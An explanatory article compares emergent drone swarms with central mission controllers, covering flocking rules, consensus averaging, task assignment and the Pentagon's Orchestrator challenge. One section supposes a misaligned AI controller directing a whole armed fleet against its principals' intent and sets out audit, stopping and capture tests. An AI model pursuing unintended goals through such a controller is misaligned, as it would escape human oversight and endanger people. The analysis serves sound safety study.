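# Decentralized Drone Swarms and Central Mission Controllers: Who Decides, and Who Can Check, Stop or Capture Them

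## What are the two ways of running a group of drones?

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. One person can steer one drone by hand and perhaps direct a few more, but nobody can steer fifty. A large group therefore depends on software to keep the drones apart, divide the work and respond to what they find. Engineers can either put that software on every drone, so that the group's behaviour emerges from many small reactions, or put it in one place and direct every drone from there. This choice largely determines who makes which decisions, and therefore who can check them, stop them or take control of them.

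An *emergent swarm* is a group of drones whose collective behaviour results from each drone reacting to its neighbours and surroundings, without a planner directing the group. Each drone follows *local rules*, which are instructions it can apply using only what it senses or receives from nearby drones. The usual comparison is a flock of starlings, which turns as if it had a leader, though each bird seems to react only to the birds around it.

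The opposite design has a *mission controller*, one piece of software that gathers information from all the drones and assigns each its task. It may run on a ground station or on one of the drones. Both designs also have a separate *operator*, the human who gives the group its mission and may approve or halt actions. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that robot swarms, unlike natural ones, ultimately work at the direction of human decision makers.

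The two designs differ in how much the operator's side decides in advance. Vásárhelyi (2026), a physicist who has built both kinds, explains in *Drone Swarms* that the operator of a decentralized system defines only the "what" of the mission and leaves the "how" to the drones, whereas a central system specifies each drone's exact actions. The designs therefore differ in where they place *decision authority*, the power to make a choice that the rest of the system acts on, such as the goal, the target or when to stop.

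### A search with 24 drones

Suppose an operator has 24 drones to search a 6 km by 4 km rectangle of open country, or one drone per square kilometre. The drones have to find a vehicle somewhere in the rectangle, follow it and ask the operator whether to strike.

A mission controller would divide the rectangle into 24 squares, assign each drone to a square (by distance or remaining battery, for example) and send out 24 flight paths. From then on, it would collect every drone's position and camera reports. In an emergent swarm, the operator would load every drone with the boundary of the area, a description of the vehicle and a spacing rule, under which each drone moves away from neighbours that are too close and towards those that are too far away. Since the drones take off close together, they would spread out until they reached the boundary and settle roughly a kilometre apart. No drone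 would have an assigned square, and the rule doesn't guarantee that each square would contain exactly one drone.

Planners used to ordinary aircraft can find the second procedure strange. When the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones that work out their own paths in flight, officials asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to learn to think of a "box", limited in space and time, in which the drones could fly, instead of a route.

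### Four models, from central to emergent

Many arrangements fall between these extremes. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the military case for swarms in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014). In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), he ranked four models of control from most to least centralized.

Under **central control**, every drone sends its information to a central planner, which then tasks each drone individually. This takes a lot of bandwidth (the amount of data a radio link can carry), because the planner must receive reports from the whole group and send instructions back. But the group can reach an optimal plan, or at least a good enough one, fairly quickly. Central control is also the most predictable arrangement. Vásárhelyi notes that a planner can fix where every drone will be at every moment,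 so the same mission can run the same way twice. Scharre worries that a detailed plan is brittle, because if the vehicle turns off the road, the plan is out of date until the planner receives that information and sends a new one.

**Hierarchical control** puts "squad" leaders, which are themselves programs or drones, between the top controller and the other drones. In the search, four leaders might each direct six drones over a 3 km by 2 km block, while a higher-level controller directs the leaders. Scharre groups this model with central control when he discusses planning, saying that both reach a decent solution quickly but need a lot of bandwidth. But he counts local squad commanders as a form of decentralization when he discusses reaction, since a leader near the vehicle can respond without waiting for the top controller. An expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought that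 the model works best in small groups, because orders relayed through leaders take longer to arrive as the group grows.

In **consensus**, drones exchange values with their neighbours until they agree on one. Scharre mentions votes and auctions. Once a drone has spotted the vehicle, the group could auction the job of following it. Each drone bids its distance from the vehicle and passes on the lowest bid it has received. After some rounds, all the drones that can still reach one another have identified the same winner. The messages are short, so a low-bandwidth link between drones is enough, but the rounds take time. The operator knows the rule in advance but not the winner, which depends on where the drones are.

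**Emergent coordination** can work without direct messages. Drones may watch each other, as flocking birds do, or respond to changes that other drones have made in the environment, as termites do when they build. Biologists call the second method stigmergy. Without messages between drones, a jammer has none to block, and each drone can react at once to what is in front of it. But the group may need many repetitions to find the best overall arrangement, and the operator may not be able to predict what a particular drone will do.

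A central planner is faster at producing a good plan for the whole group, while drones that decide for themselves react faster to a surprise. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider a third kind of speed, the delay between the operator's command and the group's response. They expect this delay to be shorter in decentralized designs because the command goes to the whole group at once and no controller has to translate it into separate instructions. Their ranking is based on interviews and reasoning, and they offer it as an analytical tool, so it is more a hypothesis about real drones than a finding.

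They also distinguish how commands reach the drones from how the drones then make decisions among themselves, which Scharre's list treats as one matter. For example, a group can share its data by consensus and still follow a leader along a route. Scharre expected swarms to mix models, and thought the best swarm would change its model as the available bandwidth changed.

Practice has so far favoured central control. Vásárhelyi's research team demonstrated decentralized flight with 50 to 100 real quadcopters outdoors and up to 5,000 simulated ones, and founded a company based on that work in 2015. Demand for large decentralized swarms never really developed, and the company moved into drone shows, where central control already handles several thousand drones at a time. Vásárhelyi reports that the largest military swarms have also ended up under central control. He now has a business interest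 in centrally controlled shows, although his conclusion contradicts what he and his colleagues had believed for years. Shows also take place over short distances with a stable radio network, so his success there is weaker evidence about a search in which somebody is trying to jam the links.

### What the word "swarm" leaves open

People call almost any large group of drones a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use the word for any system of several robots that coordinate their actions towards a goal, which would cover all four of Scharre's models. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, applies it to a test bed of eight aircraft that the British Army has been flying. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, argue that no true drone swarm exists anywhere. They exclude light shows, drones that follow a leader, and a hundred drones controlled by one person.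 Bates heads a start-up that licenses the kind of distributed software she and Quick want the Pentagon to buy, which is a reason for caution about their claim that everyone else is wrong. But their complaint about the word is fair, because "swarm" combines three properties that can vary separately.

One is the number of drones that a single person supervises. Scharre said in an interview (Roght, 2017, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*) that a person who gives each vehicle its own tasks can handle fewer than ten. A person who gives one task to the whole group can command 50, or 1,000, because the size of the group hardly changes the operator's job. This is true whether a controller or the drones themselves divide up the task.

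Another is how autonomous each drone is, meaning how much it can do without outside instructions. The size of a group doesn't show how autonomous its drones are. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and an external computer commanded them all. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* describes the drones in such a show as pixels, with one central system controlling the group's movement a step at a time. But a centrally controlled drone can also avoid obstacles, recognize a vehicle and fly itself home, while still going only where the controller sends it.

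The remaining property is whether the group is coordinated by one computer, several leaders, or all the drones. This property separates an emergent swarm from a group with a mission controller, and an onlooker usually cannot see it. *A Bird-Like Flock of Autonomous Drones* (Yong, 2014) describes ten quadcopters, built by a team under the physicist Tamás Vicsek, flying over a field outside Budapest. They flew in formation and could follow instructions, but each worked out its own path using satellite positioning and radio contact with the others. From the ground, they might have looked centrally directed.

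Bates and Quick imagine a battle that shows how the three can vary independently. On the Blue side, one operator controls 500 drones in scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy and avoids collisions on its own. Blue has very many drones per person, and each drone is fairly autonomous, but Bates and Quick still class its control as central. The 500 Red drones keep a shared picture of the battle over short-range links and divide the targets among themselves, one drone to each. One person could have given Red its mission too. The Red drones belong under consensus in Scharre's list because they have to agree on that shared picture, which his emergent model doesn't require.

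### Why one program over many weapons is a safety question

The US Department of War is paying for software that would let one person command many different machines. In January, the department's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a prize challenge with the Navy and another Pentagon group, worth up to $100 million. The challenge is to build an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into tasks for a whole fleet. In November the department said that the programme had advanced and linked it to its plan to field cheap, expendable drones in large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators have tested the entries live, but the department will publish results only after the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle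 Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

DIU's announcement leaves open how much of the coordination would happen on the vehicles. If most of it happens in the orchestrator, the orchestrator is a mission controller, and a more powerful one than the software behind a light show. Light-show software follows a script, while the orchestrator has to fill in whatever the commander leaves out of a plain-language order. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the partner group, said that the human must always keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. There are no public test results yet to show whether any entry meets that requirement.

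An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its principals, the people entitled to direct it, did not intend. A misaligned controller may fully understand an order and still work towards something else, unlike a controller that sends a drone to the wrong square because its map is old. People who study AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain power which humans cannot take back, have reason to care where in a fleet such a system sits. Using force on a large scale has normally required many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. A program that tasks every armed drone in a fleet would need far less cooperation, because the drones carry out its orders unless a separate safeguard prevents them.

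Three tests show how the choice of design affects safety. The first, *audit*, is whether anyone can establish before a mission what the system will do, or afterwards why it did what it did. If the 24 drones followed the wrong vehicle, investigators would want to know which drone reported a match and which program or person acted on the report. The second, *stopping*, is whether the operator can make all 24 break off, including any that have lost radio contact. The third, *capture*, is whether anyone can gain effective control of the group's behaviour against the intentions of those entitled to direct it. An outsider might attempt this by breaking into the controller or corrupting some of the drones, while a misaligned controller would already be directing the drones and would not need to break in. Scharre thought decentralization was a strong defence against capture, because an attacker could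 hijack parts of a swarm that has no central controller but not the whole swarm.

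## How do drones act together when each follows only local rules?

Scharre argues that nobody can hijack a whole emergent swarm at once, on the assumption that no single program gives the drones their orders. But the drones influence one another, because each drone's next movement depends on what its neighbours are doing. This influence holds the group together and can give some drones more sway than others.

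### One drone's control loop

Every drone in an emergent swarm repeats a cycle many times a second. It measures its position and velocity (speed and direction), exchanges these values with nearby drones, works out how far away each neighbour is and how differently it is moving, and then sets its own velocity.

*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes this cycle in detail for quadcopters flown outdoors. Each quadcopter carried a satellite positioning receiver, a small computer and two radios. One radio broadcast messages ten times a second over a short range, and the other once a second over a longer range. Each 46-byte message contained the time, the drone's position and velocity, and some safety data, but no commands. A receiving drone's computer subtracted its own position and velocity from the neighbour's, used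 the differences to calculate a desired velocity, and sent that velocity to the autopilot 20 times a second.

In a typical flight, nearby drones received only 40 to 80% of the broadcasts. Reception was almost perfect within 20 m, but long gaps began to appear beyond 50 m. When a neighbour's message was missing, the computer projected the neighbour's path in a straight line at its last known velocity. Losing contact with a distant drone matters less because a collision with it is less likely. But a drone that only broadcasts gets no acknowledgement, as Vásárhelyi points out, so it has to infer whether the others have received its messages.

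### Reynolds's three rules

The best-known rules for turning these differences into movement come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each one's path. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, he gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, which engineers now usually call separation, alignment and cohesion. Under separation, a boid steers away from neighbours that are too close. Under alignment, it tries to match its neighbours' speed and direction. Under cohesion, it moves towards the centre of its neighbours.

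Each rule suggests a velocity, and the simplest way to combine the suggestions is a weighted sum:

v = aS + bA + cC

Here v is the drone's new velocity. S, A and C are the velocities given by the separation, alignment and cohesion rules, and the weights a, b and c set how much each contributes to v.

Suppose one of the 24 search drones has a neighbour very close on its east side, and most of the other nearby drones are further away in the same direction. The separation rule produces a velocity of 2 m/s west, cohesion produces 1 m/s east, and alignment produces 5 m/s north. If all three weights are 1, the drone flies north at 5 m/s and drifts west at 1 m/s. As the gap widens, separation weakens until cohesion balances it and the drift stops. If the engineers had set the cohesion weight to 2, separation and cohesion would already have cancelled out at the original gap, and the group would fly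 closer together. The weights therefore determine the spacing without anyone assigning the drone a position.

Reynolds found that a weighted average of the accelerations produced by each rule worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight but badly in emergencies. If one rule called for a left turn to avoid a wall and another called for a right turn, the two largely cancelled out and the boid flew straight on. So he put the rules in order of priority. He allotted as much of the boid's limited acceleration as necessary to collision avoidance, and divided whatever was left among the other rules.

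He also found that a flock looked natural only if each boid had a limited view. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a widely scattered flock converged on that point all at once. Once the boids responded only to those nearby, a flock could split to go around an obstacle.

To let one animator direct the whole flock, Reynolds added a "migratory urge", a target that the animation script could pass to every boid at once. He led the flock around by moving the target ahead of it, while each boid still computed its own path.

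### How averaging spreads a heading

Alignment can spread a heading through a group even when most of the drones never exchange messages with each other. In the simplest version, the consensus update, each drone replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values, and all the drones repeat this step together.

Four drones fly in a line, each in radio contact only with the drones next to it. Their headings, in degrees clockwise from north, are 0, 0, 40 and 80. In the first step, drone 2 averages its own heading with those of drones 1 and 3 (0, 0 and 40) and gets 13.3. Drone 4 has only one neighbour, so it averages 40 and 80 and gets 60.

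| Step | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 13.3 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 37.8 | 50 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 20.7 | 35.2 | 43.9 |

After 14 steps, all four headings are within one degree of each other, and they converge on 28 degrees. This is lower than the ordinary average of the starting headings, 30 degrees, because the two middle drones have more neighbours and so their headings affect the result more.

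The final heading depends on a weighted total that stays the same at every step. This total is the sum of each drone's heading multiplied by the number of values it averages, which is 2 for the drones at the ends and 3 for those in the middle. At the start, the total is (2 × 0) + (3 × 0) + (3 × 40) + (2 × 80) = 280. After one step, it is 0 + 40 + 120 + 120, which is also 280. When all the drones share one heading, the total is ten times that heading, so the heading must be 28.

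If drones 3 and 4 swapped places at the start but kept their headings, the group would settle on 32 degrees instead, because the drone heading 80 degrees would now have two neighbours. The effect of position can be much larger. Suppose one of the 24 search drones could reach all the others, and each of them could reach only that one. Although all 24 would run the same program and have equal rank, the well-connected drone would have 34% of the influence on the final value, and every other drone would have about 3%.

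Engineers can avoid this inequality with an update in which both drones in each linked pair move towards each other's value by the same amount. The group of four then settles on 30. With the simpler rule, a drone's influence depends on which drones are in contact, and that changes as they move. Both rules assume that every drone follows them. A single drone that did not update its value could gradually pull all the others to it. Real programs would average directions as arrows rather than as numbers, because the numerical average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which points south when both drones are flying roughly north.

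### Fading claims instead of marks

Averaging works for a heading, which all the drones can share, but it doesn't help them divide up an area, where each drone should choose a different square. Another approach is stigmergy, coordination through marks left in the surroundings. Ants, for example, leave a trail of pheromone, a scent that gets stronger as more ants use the trail and evaporates when they stop.

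Drones can imitate this with digital marks. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated 34 drones that had to fill 34 positions in a picture, such as a star or a heart. Every drone keeps a table showing which drone has claimed each position. A drone that holds a position renews its claim at every step, and the claim grows stronger the longer the drone holds it. Without renewal, the claim fades according to this formula:

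strength = L × 2^(−t/h)

L is the strength of the claim when the drone last renewed it, t is the number of steps since then, and h is the claim's half-life in steps. The drones broadcast their tables and merge the tables they receive. If two drones have recently renewed claims to the same position, the clearly stronger claim wins. If the claims are about equally strong, the closer drone gets the position. Unlike an ant's trail, which attracts other ants, a claim keeps other drones away.

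The drones store the marks in memory and share them by radio, so they lose one advantage of stigmergy in physical surroundings, which is that it needs no messages. When Horaira stopped the drones from sharing their tables, they never completed the picture.

Fading claims let the group recover from a loss that nobody reports. A crashed drone stops renewing its claim, and after about 79 steps (which would be about eight seconds at ten steps per second) the claim is weak enough for another drone to take the position. In one test, Horaira removed half of the drones from the finished picture without notifying the others. In 96% of runs, the survivors filled at least 90% of the most important positions within 400 steps. The median time was 186 steps.

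For comparison, a central planner took 27 steps, but it knew every drone's position and never lost a message, so a real one would probably be slower. With a shorter half-life, the group would repair the picture sooner, but a working drone would be more likely to lose its position when its messages didn't get through.

In the hardest setting, where half of all messages were lost, the drones formed the picture within 800 steps in 78% of runs. When claims did not fade, the drones did so in 24% of runs, because an incorrect claim could block a position permanently.

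Horaira's drones also chose positions partly at random, as simulated ants do, but the results give little reason to think that this randomness is what makes the system work. A simpler program that used the same fading claims but always picked the best available position formed the picture at least as reliably in the hardest setting and repaired it faster, in a median of 128 steps. Horaira's own method did better on unfamiliar shapes.

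In the search, the 24 squares could replace the positions in the picture. If a drone crashed, its claim would fade, and a drone from a less important square could move in before the operator noticed the loss. But Horaira's results all come from simulations in which the drones move on a flat surface and can sense exactly where their close neighbours are.

### Flocks outdoors

In the 2018 experiment, Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters at the same height, so the drones couldn't avoid a collision by passing above or below each other. The drones also had to cope with wind, lost messages and positioning errors of 2 to 3 m. They flew at 4, 6 or 8 m/s inside a square with sides of 200 to 260 m. The square's walls existed only in software, as did the obstacles in some flights. At the time, this was the largest outdoor flock to avoid both collisions and obstacles without central control.

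The drones followed a modified version of Reynolds's rules. Separation pushed two drones apart more strongly the closer they came. Alignment took account of how quickly a drone can brake, so two drones could have quite different velocities when far apart but had to match more closely as the gap narrowed. The virtual walls kept the group together in place of a cohesion rule. Near a wall, the program added an imaginary drone flying inwards, and the real drone adjusted its velocity to match.

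The flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and no drones collided. On average, a drone's nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 m away, and the smallest gaps were about 5 to 15 m. The flock sometimes flew back and forth along the diagonals of the square and sometimes circled inside it, although nobody had programmed either pattern. The researchers chose flights with typical patterns for detailed analysis, so the results give no failure rate.

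The team's later work with larger groups also covered dense air traffic, according to Vásárhelyi. Other researchers have made the test harder by disturbing the flock. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten small quadcopters near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 km/h. Each drone responded only to the one or two neighbours that affected it most. In some flights, an eleventh drone repeatedly flew towards the centre of the group.

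The researchers kept the attraction between the drones fixed and varied how strongly they aligned with each other. When alignment was weak, the drones stayed together but flew in different directions, and when it was strong, they all flew the same way. Between these two states, small disturbances had large effects. In one flight in this middle range, the intruder approached head-on, and the whole flock turned 180 degrees and briefly flew after it. The drones were flying in the same direction again within five or six seconds. This sensitivity helps a flock respond quickly to a threat but also makes the flock more vulnerable to errors in its own measurements.

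In the same experiment, the researchers switched alignment from weak to strong on all ten drones, and the flock lined up in about 5 seconds. When they switched it back, the drones took about 15 seconds to return to flying in different directions. Anyone able to change this one setting on every drone could change the whole flock's behaviour without giving any drone a route.

The Bordeaux flock also depended on a ground station, which sent the drones' positions to each drone's control program and relayed the program's commands to the drone. The flights therefore tested whether the rules work on real aircraft in wind, but not whether the flock would keep flying without the ground station. The 2018 drones calculated their velocities on board and exchanged data directly, so they are better evidence that a flock can fly without a central computer.

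### Tuning before take-off

ABC News, in *Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm*, fairly describes the Hungarian drones as choosing their paths "without pre-programming or centralized control", but the researchers did a great deal of central work on the rules before take-off.

The 2018 rules had 11 adjustable settings, such as the distance at which separation begins. Vásárhelyi and colleagues tuned them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tests many combinations of settings and builds new ones from the best. For each flying speed, it tested 100 combinations in each of 150 rounds. These 15,000 simulations, each covering ten minutes of flight by 100 drones, took a supercomputer between two and six days. The algorithm scored the flock as a whole on six measures, including collision risk, speed and how well the drones' movements matched.

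The winning settings still allowed occasional collisions in simulation, because the algorithm also rewarded flocks that stayed connected and moved together, which favoured flying close together. So the researchers strengthened separation by hand before the real flights, accepting a sparser flock. They also strengthened alignment to stop the drones swinging back and forth, though this made the flock more sluggish.

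Settings that suit one group may not suit another. In simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues, a flock of 20 drones needed much stronger alignment than a flock of ten to fly equally well in one direction. Horaira also tried tuning 17 settings on just two shapes, without the most difficult radio conditions. With those settings, the drones never formed a heart under the hardest conditions, although a heart was one of the two training shapes. With settings Horaira chose by hand, they formed one in 63% of runs.

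This tuning gives the engineers considerable authority over an emergent swarm, even if they send it no commands in flight. They decide what counts as good behaviour for the group and load the resulting settings onto every drone. A mistake or a deliberate change in those settings would affect all the drones at once.

### Tasks that local rules do badly

Vásárhelyi describes decentralized flight as "locally rational", meaning that each drone makes a sensible choice for its own situation but the group may miss the best overall plan. How far the group falls short depends on the task. Under normal radio conditions, Horaira's drones took a median of 104 steps to form a picture, compared with 95 for the central planner, and their final assignment of drones to positions was within 1% of the best possible. The gap was far wider after half the group was suddenly lost, when the remaining drones first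 had to wait for old claims to fade.

Local rules can also fail when exactly one drone should do a job. In Horaira's system, two drones that claim the same position resolve the conflict once each has received the other's table. If only one table gets through, both drones may keep the position for a while, or both may give it up. This leaves a brief flaw in a picture formed by drones, but if the job were to follow the vehicle, the swarm could lose it when both drones gave up the job.

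Simple local rules are also poorly suited to missions with several stages. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that rules as simple as theirs limit how well a swarm can represent complex goals, and they suggest adding a higher layer of decision-making. The rules for separation, alignment and cohesion can spread 24 drones over an area, but they include no instruction to recognize a vehicle, send one drone after it and wait for the operator's approval. Engineers would have to program those stages separately.

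Separation doesn't guarantee that drones will never collide. In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, Schildbach (2025) notes that repulsion-based methods trade safety against performance and offer no formal guarantee. He proposes a stricter rule, which all the robots adopt in advance, much as drivers adopt traffic rules. At every moment, each robot works out where it and every other robot would travel if they all braked in a straight line. It then makes only moves after which it can still stop on its own side of the midpoint between itself and each other robot.

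Schildbach proves that this method prevents collisions between the robots without communication. But the proof assumes identical robots, synchronized clocks, perfect measurements and no wind, and he tested the method only in numerical examples. Horaira also gave collision avoidance its own layer of software. His drones collided in all 720 test runs without that layer. With it, they overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, mostly in dense crowds.

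Crowding may get worse as flocks grow. When a large flock reaches a wall, the drones behind press towards those in front, and the gaps at the front can become dangerously small. Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated flocks of up to 1,000 drones but warn that very large groups would still need a solution to this problem.

Vásárhelyi would now use local decisions only where they bring a clear benefit. His examples are last-minute collision avoidance, conflicts between nearby drones, the first processing of each drone's sensor data, and cooperative tasks that require drones to adapt as they go. He would leave as much of the rest as possible to central control.

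## How does one mission controller direct every drone?

In an emergent swarm, each drone runs its own control loop. A mission controller adds a central loop for the whole group. It combines the drones' reports into one picture, assigns tasks, checks the plan against the mission's limits and sends out orders, then repeats the process with the next reports. Each drone's software still keeps it level and on its path, but the controller sets the destination.

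### Once round the loop

Suppose the 24 search drones are in the air, one over each square kilometre. Every second, each drone sends its number, position, velocity and remaining battery, along with anything its camera has recognized.

The controller has to work out which reports describe the same object. Drone 9 reports a vehicle on a road near the edge of its square, and five seconds later drone 10 reports one 80 m further along. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 83 m in that time, so the controller can treat the two sightings as one vehicle. If the second report had come after only one second, either the drones must have seen two vehicles or one of the positions must have been wrong. A mistake here affects every later step, because the controller plans for all the drones from the same picture.

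Next, the controller chooses a drone to follow the vehicle. Drone 10 is closest but has only six minutes of battery left, so the controller picks drone 11 and divides drone 11's square between two neighbouring drones.

The controller then checks this plan against limits, such as a ban on flying over a village. A limit that concerns one drone and one task is simple to apply, because the controller can rule out that pairing before it starts planning. A rule that the drones must always form an unbroken radio chain back to the ground station is harder, because whether one drone's position is acceptable depends on where the others are.

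An order can consist of just a few points on the map and a starting time. Each drone acknowledges its order. If no acknowledgement arrives, the controller can't determine whether the order or the reply was lost, so it resends the order under the same number. A drone that already has the order ignores the copy. The drones share a starting time because otherwise one following the new plan could fly into the path of one still following the old plan.

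The controller replans when new reports no longer fit the plan, but it can do this too readily. If two drones are almost equally far from a square, small positioning errors could make the controller swap their tasks every second, and neither drone would get there. Engineers can prevent this by having the controller add a penalty to a new plan for each task it changes.

### Matching 24 drones to 24 squares

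At the start of the search, the controller has to decide which drone goes to which square. It can send the first drone to any of 24 squares, the second to any of the remaining 23, and so on. This gives 24 × 23 × … × 1, or about 6.2 × 10²³, ways to match the drones to the squares. A computer that checked a billion of these per second would take about 20 million years to check them all.

In 1955 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published the Hungarian method, which can find the match between drones and squares with the lowest total flying time without trying every one. An example with three drones shows how it works. The table gives each drone's flying time to each square in minutes.

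| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Drone B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Drone C | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The obvious approach is to assign the shortest flight first. That sends A to square 1 and leaves B with square 2 and C with square 3, for a total of 15 minutes.

The Hungarian method first subtracts the smallest number in each row (2, 3 and 6) from every number in that row, and then does the same for each column (0, 1 and 1).

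| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drone B | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Drone C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Now the controller looks for a match that uses only zeros. B has to take square 1, so A takes square 2 and C takes square 3. In the original table, these flights take 3, 3 and 7 minutes, or 13 in total.

Every match uses exactly one number from each row and each column, so the subtractions lower every match's total by the same 13 minutes. None of the remaining numbers is negative, so no match can have a lower total than one that now adds up to zero. In larger tables, the zeros often don't give a complete match at first, and the method keeps adjusting the subtractions until they do. In standard versions, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones. For 24 drones, an ordinary computer needs a small fraction of a second.

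The best way to match drones to squares depends on what the operator wants to minimize. Suppose one matching of two drones to two squares takes 1 and 8 minutes, and the other takes 5 minutes each. The first has the lower total, but the second has both drones in place three minutes sooner. Someone has to choose between these goals before the algorithm runs.

### What makes planning hard again

The Hungarian method works when each drone does one job, each job needs one drone, and the value of each pairing doesn't depend on the others. Many missions don't meet these conditions.

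Some tasks need several drones. If the operator has eight different jobs that each need a team of three, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ ways to divide up the 24 drones. That is far fewer than the 24! ways to give a different job to each of 24 drones, but the problem is harder because the value of adding a drone to a team may depend on the other two. For instance, a second drone with a heat-sensing camera may add little to a team that already has one. Nobody knows an algorithm guaranteed to find the best teams quickly as the group grows, so planners usually accept a good answer rather than the best one.

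When the target is moving, the drone best placed to reach it can change during the flight. The vehicle travels at 60 km/h, so a drone with a top speed of 54 km/h would never catch it from behind. The right drone may therefore be one that is several kilometres ahead on the road. To choose a drone, the controller has to predict the vehicle's route and work out where each drone could meet it. If the vehicle turns off, the controller has to do this again.

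The drones also need paths that keep them apart. If the controller assigns destinations to minimize the total straight-line distance on a flat map, no two paths cross, because swapping the destinations of two drones whose paths crossed would shorten the total. But paths can come dangerously close without crossing, and the controller can't always swap drones that carry different equipment. In these cases it has to choose routes and timings together, and a detour for one drone may block another. Finding the fastest set of collision-free routes is, in general, as intractable as finding the best teams. Planners often route the drones one at a time, each around those already planned, or put them at different heights.

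### More drones mean more reports and longer delays

All the drones report to one controller, so its work grows with the size of the group. The table compares 24 drones with 1,000, assuming that each drone sends a 46-byte message ten times a second, as the Hungarian quadcopters did, and that video takes 2 megabits per second (Mbit/s). The delay is calculated for drones that share one radio channel and take turns of five milliseconds each.

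| | 24 drones | 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Position reports | 0.09 Mbit/s | 3.7 Mbit/s |
| Live video from every drone | 48 Mbit/s | 2,000 Mbit/s |
| Time for every drone to report once | 0.12 s | 5 s |
| Pairs of drones to keep apart | 276 | 499,500 |
| Work to match drones to squares | 1 | about 72,000 times as much |

Most radio links in the field can handle position reports even from the larger group, but live video from every drone would overwhelm them. Drones can send less data by examining their own pictures and reporting only likely matches. The delay is harder to avoid. By the time the last of 1,000 drones has reported, a drone flying at 15 m/s is 75 m from the position it gave at the start of the round. Using several radio channels or putting leaders in charge of subgroups shortens the wait. Emergent swarms are less affected because each drone's load depends on how many others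 are nearby.

### Light shows finish the planning before take-off

Drone light shows are the simplest case of central control, because the planners know everything they need beforehand. Designers draw each picture as a set of points. Software matches each drone to a point in the next picture, which is the same assignment problem as in the search, and then plans the drone's path there. It can load these timed paths onto the drones before take-off. During the show, every drone follows its path by a shared clock, and the ground crew mostly watches for faults.

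Planning in advance removes the time pressure. If 1,000 drones fly for ten minutes and the software checks the distance between every pair each half second, it has to check about 600 million distances. A computer can finish this long before the audience arrives and repeat it whenever a designer changes a picture. But the plan doesn't respond to events during the show. A drone that fails may leave a dark point in the picture, because the others have no instruction to fill it.

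Some early military tests were not much more flexible. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), drones in the US Navy's LOCUST tests flew choreographed manoeuvres, and about a dozen autonomous boats in its SWARM tests carried out very simple ones. Nobody can script the search for the vehicle this way, because the drones have to react to where it turns up.

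### From an ordinary sentence to 24 tasks

A conventional controller needs its mission in a fixed form, with coordinates for the boundary and a number for every limit. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in that form from an order written as an ordinary sentence. Engineers give the model the order, along with a list of the available vehicles and what each can do. The model writes instructions that the vehicles' software can read, and a conventional program can then reject any that are invalid or break a fixed limit.

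The model can leave the mathematics to an assignment algorithm. It can turn "search the valley but stay away from the village" into a boundary and a no-fly zone, and pass those to the algorithm. Its mistakes would then mostly be about what the operator meant.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory has tested a small version of this. Its researchers asked a group of AI agents (AI programs that carry out a task in several steps) to plan a flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, seven miles along the river and back. The agents found the most direct route that avoided no-fly zones and kept to the altitude limits. The test involved a single route, planned before take-off. According to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*, researchers have also explored how a person could give general guidance to a supervisory agent that assigns roles to a team of underwater vehicles.

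### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The largest public attempt to build such a controller for a whole fleet is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which DIU and its partners opened on 13 January 2026. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The Pentagon wants only software, not new vehicles. According to NextGenDefense, the software must work with the military's existing machines, combine data from the whole fleet in real time and stay within limits set by the operator.

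The detailed guidance for companies, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, contains sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". It also requires the software to keep working when radio contact comes and goes. The display has to show the operator which vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control", because any central picture of the swarm can look complete when some of the reports behind it are minutes old.

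DIU planned the contest as a series of rounds, called sprints, and a company that fails one is eliminated. It planned five phases over six months, starting with software development and moving on to tests with real vehicles. The later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

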